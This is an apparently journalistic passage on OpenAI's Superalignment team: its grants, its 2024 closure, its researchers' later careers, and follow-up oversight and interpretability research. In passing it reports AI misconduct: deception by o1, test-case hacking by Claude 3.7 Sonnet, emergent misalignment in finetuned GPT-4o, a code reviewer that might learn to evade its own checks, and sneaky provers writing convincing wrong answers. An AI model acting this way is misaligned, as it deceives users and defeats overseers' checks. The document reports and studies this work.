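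### What the known recipients worked on

Universities have publicly named three of the researchers funded by the payments in the table. All three received money for work on weak supervision, the subject of the team's first paper.

Chien-Ju Ho, an assistant professor of computer science at Washington University, received $133,000, according to the tax return. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* describes his project as a study of how and when weak human supervision can improve strong models. It draws an analogy to chess, where a lower-rated player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, because the champion's games rarely reach the positions the weaker player faces.

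The teacher in the analogy is the better player, while OpenAI was worried about the reverse. But the analogy still illustrates how the distance between teacher and student matters as well as the teacher's skill, as it did in the chess experiments by Burns and his coauthors.

WashU's description of its grant starts from the fact that human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and its headline is about improving machine learning models. It doesn't mention the danger of losing control of a superhuman system. The same experiments could serve to improve models and to control superhuman ones, much as RLHF served both purposes, so a university could welcome the money without taking a position on superintelligence.

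The other two named recipients are Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton, who won a joint grant to study weak-to-strong generalization. TTIC received $230,000 and Princeton $420,000, although Princeton's payment may also cover other projects. Li had joined TTIC only in the fall of 2023. TTIC lists his main interest as the theory of deep learning, including how neural networks generalize despite having far more parameters than they seem to need, and does not list alignment. He seems to be the kind of recruit OpenAI wanted, a specialist in a neighboring field whose skills carried over.

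In March 2025, Li and Arora were among the six authors of a theoretical paper on the question, which appeared at that year's ICML. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, asked whether the effect needs a sophisticated student such as GPT-4 at all. They replaced both the teacher and the student with one of the simplest neural networks that theorists study, a random feature network. It has two layers and computes

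f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Here *x* is the input, and each of the *m* terms is one unit of the network. The bottom-layer weights *w* are set at random, and σ is a fixed, simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the top-layer weights *a*, which determine how much each unit counts towards the answer, so the network can only combine random features of its input and can't learn new ones. A strong student has many more units than a weak teacher, which lets it represent a wider range of functions.

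The student in this setup has had no pretraining and learns only from the teacher's labels. Medvedev and colleagues proved that it can still outperform the teacher simply because it is larger. They also proved that this advantage has inherent limits.

This complicates the explanation that Burns and his coauthors had favored, in which weak labels bring out what a model learned in pretraining. That may well be the main reason GPT-4 did so much better than its supervisors. But if a network with no prior knowledge can also beat its teacher, a student's success does not prove that it had hidden knowledge for the labels to draw out. The difference matters for alignment because the team was counting on superhuman models to have a good internal grasp of what people want.

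The proof of a limit is also useful because a theorem can, within its assumptions, rule out a sudden failure on the next model, which experiments on a series of models can't do. But this proof is about random feature networks, which are very far from a chatbot. They don't read text or recognize when their supervisors are confused, and the proof doesn't cover a model that deliberately imitates human mistakes. The paper contributes to the theory of generalization, but a developer couldn't use it to train or check a product.

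Two researchers on the paper held a grant for exactly this subject, so the program probably funded the work, although the shared topic doesn't prove it. The program probably also funded EleutherAI's repetition of the weak-to-strong experiments on open models. EleutherAI received $250,000 and the work matched the program's first priority, but the tax return lists only the general purpose of the grant.

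### How much difference the awards made

The competition turned away 98% of its applicants, so it should have selected very good researchers. That makes the grants' effect harder to measure, because the people most likely to impress OpenAI's reviewers were also the most likely to find money elsewhere. Arora, for instance, was an eminent theorist at one of the richest universities in the world. The nonprofit's largest payments went to departments of the same standing.

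The grants could more easily change which subjects researchers chose. Li and Arora had plenty of other problems in deep learning theory to work on, and a grant reserved for weak-to-strong generalization gave them a reason to pick this one. But the December paper also gave them a reason, and it may have influenced theorists more than the grants did. Burns had told his audience that whether a student can outperform its teacher is a natural question for machine learning researchers even if they don't care about alignment, and many groups without a grant soon began working on it.

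The money is more likely to have made a difference at EleutherAI. A small nonprofit has no tuition income or endowment, and $250,000 can pay for a researcher who would otherwise have to work on something else.

Staying in the field is a poor measure of a grant's effect on professors, who keep their posts whatever they study. Li was still at TTIC and Arora still at Princeton when their paper came out, as they would have been without the grant. It is a better measure for graduate students, who have not yet chosen a specialty and an employer. A year of independent funding could easily determine whether a student writes a thesis on interpretability or on advertising auctions.

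Less is known about the students than about any other recipients. The tax return covers American institutions best and leaves out anyone OpenAI paid directly, and university press offices are more likely to write about a professor's grant than a student's fellowship. The recipients who can be identified are therefore largely the people the program was least likely to change. If the fellowships did bring new people into alignment, the evidence will be in the careers of perhaps three dozen former students, whose names OpenAI has not published.

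## The end of the team in May 2024 and where its researchers went

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days and explained his reasons publicly on May 17. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report from that same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's other research. Four days later, Kahn reported that OpenAI had told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. The team had lost its leaders and its separate claim on OpenAI's resources, but most of its researchers still worked at the company the following week.

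OpenAI gave Leike's role to John Schulman, one of its cofounders and a creator of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team*. Schulman left for Anthropic within three months, in August 2024.

The two leaders expressed very different views of OpenAI when they left. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that was "both safe and beneficial". AGI usually means a system as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Leike wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed over what the company should put first, and that the dispute had come to "a breaking point".

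Polite farewells from that spring are weak evidence of what departing employees thought. OpenAI had been making them sign an agreement not to criticize the company or even acknowledge the clause, or they could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. Leike's criticism carries more weight because people in his position had a financial reason to keep quiet.

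### How much computing power the team was owed

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was vague enough that people could disagree about whether the company had broken it. The schedules that Kahn's source thought possible would have given the team very different amounts. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computation a year:

| Schedule | Units per year | Four-year total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
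|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 1% or 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2, then 14 to 17 | 20 | 1 or 2 |

If OpenAI had promised the team 20% every year, the shortfall that all of Kahn's half-dozen sources described plainly broke that promise. But on the slowest schedule, the team would have been due almost nothing by the time OpenAI closed it. OpenAI would even have had a practical reason to deliver late, since Leike had told Filan that the pledge included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

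The way OpenAI handled the team's requests makes this generous reading hard to believe. The team received its compute allocation through the company's ordinary quarterly budget reviews. Between reviews, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

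A company that planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year might well refuse extra requests in the first, but it would be less likely to disband the team that was supposed to use that compute. OpenAI could still have argued that other teams' work counted towards the total, as one version of its wording allowed, but neither the company nor the two executives responded to Kahn's questions.

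Kahn's sources were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. Their accounts agree on the main points, though, and Leike had said on the record that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The evidence is good that the team got much less compute than it had expected, but Kahn's article gives no figure for what it did receive, so how much less remains unclear.

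### When the trouble began

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted taking part. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the problems with compute got worse after this. They blamed Sutskever's loss of influence, saying he was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share. Some press reports said he was co-leading the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he had no access to that work and did not help direct it after Thanksgiving. If they are right, Leike led the team alone for more than half of its existence.

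One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had faced the shortage from the start. Both accounts can be true, because an existing shortage may have worsened in November, but they suggest different explanations for the broken promise. If the shortage began in November, a boardroom fight was largely responsible for the team's end, and OpenAI might otherwise have kept its pledge. A shortage from the start would mean that OpenAI never budgeted for the commitment it had announced. Leike spoke only of "the past few months", which fits the majority's account but doesn't rule out an earlier shortage.

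The team's public successes don't show its standing inside OpenAI. The weak-to-strong paper and the $10 million grant program came out in December 2023, about four weeks after the firing. The grants used OpenAI's money but none of the chips that its product teams wanted, and the company could celebrate the paper without promising the team anything more.

### Leike's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Leike's main criticism, in his posts on May 17, was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He also urged the colleagues he was leaving to act with the gravity appropriate to what they were building, and said he was counting on them to change the culture.

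OpenAI had lost at least six other safety researchers from various teams in the preceding months, by Kahn's count. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X, thanking Leike and saying that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as the risks grew with each model it released. They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn describes their approach as putting much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work on making later ones safe.

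The Decoder called the statement "lengthy but ultimately vague", but it did argue that people learn to make AI safe by building it, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. That works as long as the testers can recognize a bad result. OpenAI had founded the Superalignment team to prepare for models whose work people could no longer judge, and more testing of current models doesn't obviously help with those. The contrast between testing and theory also described the team poorly, since its best-known paper was a series of experiments. Neither Kahn nor The Decoder reports any answer to the complaint about compute.

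Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a skeptic about AGI arriving soon, blamed the team itself. He argued that people who gather around a distorted view of an impending evil tend to push one another towards more extreme beliefs, until they "become toxic to the organization that hosts and funds them". In his account, OpenAI's managers noticed that the team had exaggerated the danger and cut its resources accordingly.

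The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's choice of Schulman to replace Leike fits poorly with the theory that its leaders wanted to get rid of people who took AGI seriously. Schulman thought AGI might be only two or three years away. He had said that if it came much sooner than expected, developers might want to slow down training and deployment until they were confident they could handle it safely. A dispute over scarce chips, together with the trust lost in November, explains the closure at least as well.

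### What became of the twelve authors

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists twelve authors, who are the best-defined group to follow. Ten were primary authors, and the other two were Leike and Sutskever. The list dates from December 2023, before anyone knew who would leave, so it doesn't favor people who stayed in safety research. It does favor one specialty. The paper describes itself as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team", so the list leaves out many colleagues who worked on interpretability or scalable oversight.

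| Outcome | Author | Before the team | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at OpenAI | Bowen Baker | OpenAI, reinforcement learning | OpenAI, late 2025 |
| | Leo Gao | OpenAI, alignment | OpenAI, late 2025 |
| | Manas Joglekar | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, late 2025 |
| Safety research elsewhere | Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of alignment | Anthropic, 2026 |
| | Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Doctorate in neuroscience | Anthropic, 2026 |
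| Other AI work | Pavel Izmailov | Doctorate at New York University | New York University and Anthropic, early 2026 |
| | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, chief scientist | Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 |
| Outside research | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Grantmaking at the FTX Future Fund | Own investment fund, founded in 2024 |
| Unconfirmed | Collin Burns | Doctoral student at Berkeley | Briefly head of a US government AI center, April 2026 |
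| | Yining Chen | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| | Adrien Ecoffet | OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Unconfirmed |
| | Jeff Wu | OpenAI, alignment | Unconfirmed |

On this evidence, five of the twelve kept doing safety research. If the four unconfirmed authors did too, the total would be nine, so the share is between about 40% and 75%. The lower end may be slightly too high, because the evidence for the three at OpenAI is a year old. Baker and Gao worked on an interpretability paper the company published in November 2025, and Joglekar led research published a month later on training models to report their own misbehavior.

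Leike is the clearest example of a researcher continuing the same work. By the end of May 2024 he had joined Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. The Verge reported in *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* that he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, three of the main parts of the Superalignment plan. *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, lists him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

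Kirchner made the same move. In 2026 he and Leike were among the authors of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents worked on the very problem that the two had studied at OpenAI. Kirchner also worked on *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which appeared in August. (Its first author is Chen Yueh-Han, not the Yining Chen of the 2023 paper.)

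Sutskever is harder to classify. In June 2024 he cofounded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing else until it has done so. The founders said they would treat safety and capabilities as a single technical problem, and advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The company publishes very little, so outsiders can't check how much effort goes into safety and how much into capabilities. Until they can, a laboratory trying to build superintelligence belongs under "other AI work", though someone who accepts the founders' view that the two are a single problem could count all of its work as safety research.

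OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, the month before the team closed, over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputes. The grant program he had helped to create was choosing its winners at the time. He then wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays that predicts very rapid progress towards superintelligence and discusses alignment at length. He also moved from research to investing, starting a fund of the same name.

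### Burns between Anthropic and the government

Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong project, also went to Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile showed him on its technical staff from December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* (2026). In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's hub for testing the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration had changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 to stress innovation over safety.

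Burns held the position for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The administration was then in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic.

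A Commerce Department official described it more mildly, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to go in a different direction, Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, in his place. Fall has since resigned too.

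The two versions differ on whether Burns had fully taken office, and the department's version includes no reason for the change. The Post's explanation is more specific and fits the timing. Burns's employment history was on his public profile, but officials may have paid attention to it only once the appointment was under way.

In July 2026, Burns's website listed his papers and his competitive Rubik's Cube records, but no employer. As director of CAISI, he would have overseen safety tests rather than done research, and a former member of the team would have been in charge of evaluating models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

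Including Burns, four of the twelve authors are known to have worked for Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. The closure would have done far more damage if alignment researchers could have found this kind of work only at OpenAI. Anthropic, a direct competitor with similar models and an existing alignment program, could hire them quickly.

### Recruits and veterans

OpenAI had wanted the team to draw machine learning experts into alignment, but many of the people who stayed were not new to the field. Leike had been an alignment researcher at DeepMind, where he built early versions of RLHF, before he came to OpenAI. Wu was a main author on the InstructGPT paper. Gao had studied how models exploit flaws in the reward models used to train them, and Burns had already published related research at Berkeley. Kirchner, trained as a neuroscientist, had also begun writing about alignment before the team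 existed.

Izmailov is the clearest example of the kind of outsider OpenAI was looking for. He finished his doctorate at New York University in 2023, and his work on the statistical problem of choosing between competing models had won an award at ICML in 2022. He also studied how neural networks behave on data unlike their training data, which is close to the question behind weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI hired him in June 2023, according to his profile on The Org, a business directory.

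Izmailov left the team before it closed. When he and Burns presented the paper in February 2024, the host introduced him as a member of OpenAI's reasoning team who had previously worked on superalignment. Reasoning researchers train models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, mainly to make them more capable. Izmailov contributed to o1, the first model OpenAI released from this research. After moving to Anthropic, he contributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.

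As of February 2026, Izmailov's website lists him as an assistant professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic. He names reinforcement learning, reasoning, AI for science and alignment as his primary interests. In 2025 he spoke at an academic workshop on human-AI alignment, where his biography listed reasoning first. He remains interested in alignment and, as a professor, can introduce students to it, but most of the work he highlights from early 2024 onward aims to make models better at solving problems.

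A researcher who moves from alignment to reasoning may help create safety problems that former colleagues then have to solve. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay of January 2026, Leike wrote that some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had shown worrying behavior. He mentioned that o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to "hacking test cases", which means getting code to pass its tests without properly solving the task. Izmailov had contributed to both models, but many people work on models of that size, and nothing suggests that he caused these faults.

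Baker, by contrast, kept working on safety after joining the Superalignment project, including on ways to catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. He was previously known for an experiment in which simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use boxes and ramps as tools. Of the twelve, he is the best evidence that the program turned a capable machine learning researcher into a lasting alignment researcher, although he was already at OpenAI and didn't have to be recruited from outside. Ecoffet came from similar work in reinforcement learning, but his later path is unconfirmed.

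Sutskever was also a kind of recruit. He had thought about AI risk for years, but until 2023 he was known for making neural networks more powerful. The program gave him a reason to make alignment his main research, and after leaving OpenAI he co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

Of these newcomers, only Baker is known to have stayed in work that is clearly safety research. Izmailov turned mostly to other subjects, and Sutskever's work is hard to assess. Among the researchers with earlier experience in alignment, Leike, Kirchner and Gao all stayed in the field, and none is confirmed to have left. The numbers are far too small for a firm conclusion, but they fit the simplest explanation, that people who had chosen alignment before OpenAI promoted it were more likely to continue when OpenAI lost interest.

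### Two more teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed two other teams with related purposes over the next two years. One was the AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Brundage said he wanted to work on AI policy with more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams.

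The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. Altman had created the role of head of mission alignment in September 2024 to keep the company's work and culture in line with its stated purpose. "Alignment" here referred mainly to the organization, and the job did not replace a research group studying how to train superhuman models. The Next Web therefore makes the two teams sound more alike than they were when it calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment.

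Both the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams closed when their leaders left. This made them more fragile than an established department such as legal or finance, which a company seldom shuts because its head resigns. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that OpenAI had also dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. When the journalists asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The Next Web reported at the time that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims.

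The Next Web concluded that by early 2026 the people most associated with safety oversight at OpenAI had largely left or moved into roles with undefined responsibilities. This describes the leaders better than the researchers. Baker, Gao and Joglekar were all publishing safety work at OpenAI in late 2025, a year and a half after their team closed. But they no longer had a leader whose main job was to argue for that work, or a public promise of computing power to hold the company to.

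## Papers the team's members published after it closed

OpenAI went on publishing the team's research after disbanding it. Three papers came out in June and July 2024, from Superalignment groups that worked on scalable oversight, interpretability and games between models. Leike, who had already joined Anthropic, was an author of all three. The interpretability researchers thanked David Farhi for supporting their work after Leike and Sutskever left, so the closure did not stop every project. OpenAI now uses a successor to the scalable oversight group's bug-finding critic every day, and its researchers still study models with sparse autoencoders. Research on the prover-verifier game has continued mainly in small academic studies.

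### A critic that finds bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues started from a GPT-4-family model and built CriticGPT, the kind of bug-finding critic that Leike had described in 2023.

Training a critic is awkward because somebody has to know what it ought to find. Many of ChatGPT's answers contain no serious bug, and when one does, the person rating the critiques may miss it too. McAleese and colleagues got around this by paying contractors to add bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The training had three steps:

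1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor also runs an existing critic and checks that it misses the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description. They know where the bug is, so they can easily tell which critiques found it.
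3. The researchers use these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

Leike had suggested planting flaws as a way to test critics. In this paper, planted flaws also made up most of the training data, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

The researchers then added a search. They had CriticGPT write 28 versions of each critique and chose the one with the highest total of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages quoted from the code

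A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that someone could bypass this check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir-old".

For comparison, contractors reviewed code without help. They came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On inserted bugs, raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught far more of the bugs. The contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and some didn't know the software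 libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought better human reviewers could surely beat the model.

OpenAI published conflicting accounts of how CriticGPT did on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. According to *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing the work, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. If the post is right, the figure doesn't compare CriticGPT with people. The 80% result is safer to rely on, but it comes from artificial bugs much like those CriticGPT trained on.

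CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. In another experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were much more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than those CriticGPT wrote by itself. A second contractor preferred them to unassisted critiques more than 60% of the time. But contractors working with CriticGPT were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so they contributed mostly by removing false alarms. They can only do this when they recognize a false alarm, and OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading an invented bug.

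The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down about as severely only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even so, it found many errors in data that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT.

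McAleese and colleagues did not run the most important test, which would have compared a chatbot trained on critic-assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings. They considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF work. CriticGPT's best-documented successor instead reviews code that programmers and AI agents are about to add to a project. One of CriticGPT's creators led the work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had "shaped our methods" but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT read short, isolated answers, while the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. It checks every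 proposed code change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

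In an invented example, catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. This rule suits a busy programmer but is worse for catching rare, deliberate sabotage. For checks during training, OpenAI prioritizes catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms.

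The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so it might learn to get past its own checks. Programmers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and on 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues considered these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight was still working, but they had no clean way to measure it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) extends AI review to agents' actions, with a separate agent approving or blocking risky steps that would otherwise need a person's permission.

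In a talk with the same title as the 2025 post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presented the code reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice". Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no scalable oversight methods in production at a frontier developer, which therefore holds only under a narrower definition. The reviewer is the strongest case of a Superalignment idea reaching everyday use, though not all the credit belongs to the program. OpenAI researchers had trained models to write critiques before the team existed, and a company that sells a coding agent has good commercial reasons to build a code reviewer.

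### Splitting GPT-4's activity into features

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed a way to apply sparse autoencoders to a model as large as GPT-4. A language model represents each word or piece of a word it reads as a long list of numbers, with each concept spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate that list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognizable concept.

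Their autoencoder makes two calculations:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers and *b* is an offset that is the same for every input. The matrix W₁ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 2 and the scores are 0.1, 2.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 0.2, TopK keeps only 2.3 and 1.7. W₂ then uses the remaining features to build *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

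Earlier autoencoders for language models limited the number of active features with a penalty on their total activity. The penalty also weakened the features that should have been active, and researchers had to adjust its strength by trial and error. The top-k rule, which dates from 2013, lets them choose the number directly. Gao and colleagues found that it gave more accurate reconstructions for the same number of active features, and that its advantage grew with scale. The rule's main drawback is that every word gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated its meaning.

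Large autoencoders also tend to have many dead features, which never activate. In one Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million features, only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no precautions. To prevent this, they started training with W₁ as a mirror image of W₂ and gave dead features the separate task of predicting what the reconstruction had missed. In their largest run, which trained 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (pieces of text), only 7% were dead.

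To see how much the autoencoder had captured, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This was a large loss, though less than 90% of GPT-4's ability, because predictions improve slowly as compute grows. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure that earlier studies had used, but that measure compares the reconstruction with deleting the layer's activity altogether, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. To their credit, Gao and colleagues put the less flattering figure in the main text and the 98.2% in a footnote.

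What the reconstruction leaves out matters for safety because a lie detector built on these features could overlook it. Gao and colleagues also said that much of the feature activity they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single concept. They warned about explanations that merely sound right. One feature in earlier work responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well on an automated test.

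OpenAI kept using the method, and in 2025 it helped explain an effect that other researchers had named emergent misalignment. They had found that finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on several subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

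To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared each feature's activity before and after the bad training. They picked 1,000 of the features whose activity had increased most and artificially strengthened each one in the original model. They found ten that strongly affected misalignment, and a "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the badly trained versions behave better. In some cases its activity also revealed a problem before the researchers' ordinary tests did, so they proposed using such features as an early warning system.

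This is much closer to what Leike had wanted from interpretability than anything in the 2024 paper. The method pointed to a cause that the researchers hadn't specified in advance, and they confirmed it by intervening in the model. But they already knew the model was misaligned and had a healthy version to compare it with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for candidate causes without that comparison. They took good and bad answers by one model to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature had contributed to the difference. The same "provocative" feature ranked highest for two separate problems, emergent misalignment and a tendency to endorse users' beliefs inappropriately.

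*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on these findings. It describes the persona feature as one of several results that point to the same internal structure, and reports that this structure was present before any harmful finetuning.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They warned that when researchers explain a model through a learned set of features, the explanation may partly reflect the features they chose. They instead made small models easier to interpret by training them on Python code with most of the connections forced to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest model. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. One model used nine connections to decide whether a piece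 of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

The researchers also correctly predicted that a model that had to close nested lists would fail on longer ones. It worked out the nesting depth by averaging over the text so far, so a longer list would weaken the signal. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on longer lists.

These sparse models are very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues thought they were unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Early outside reactions differ. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is favorable, as its title suggests, but it cites a critique called "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that they may make sense to people without describing what the model does.

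Researchers would have applied sparse autoencoders to large models even without the Superalignment team. Anthropic had published its work on them in 2023, and the 2024 paper used Anthropic's design as its baseline. The team contributed a simpler training method, better ways to evaluate the autoencoders, and code that anyone could use. Dupré la Tour was still developing the method at OpenAI a year and a half after the team closed.

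### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that a model can learn to give correct answers in a form that nobody can follow. Using grade-school math problems, they trained a large GPT-4-family model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

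Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were "legible", or easy to check. They adapted a game that Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover is either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers then retrain the verifier with the sneaky solutions included, so that similar ones no longer convince it, and begin another round.

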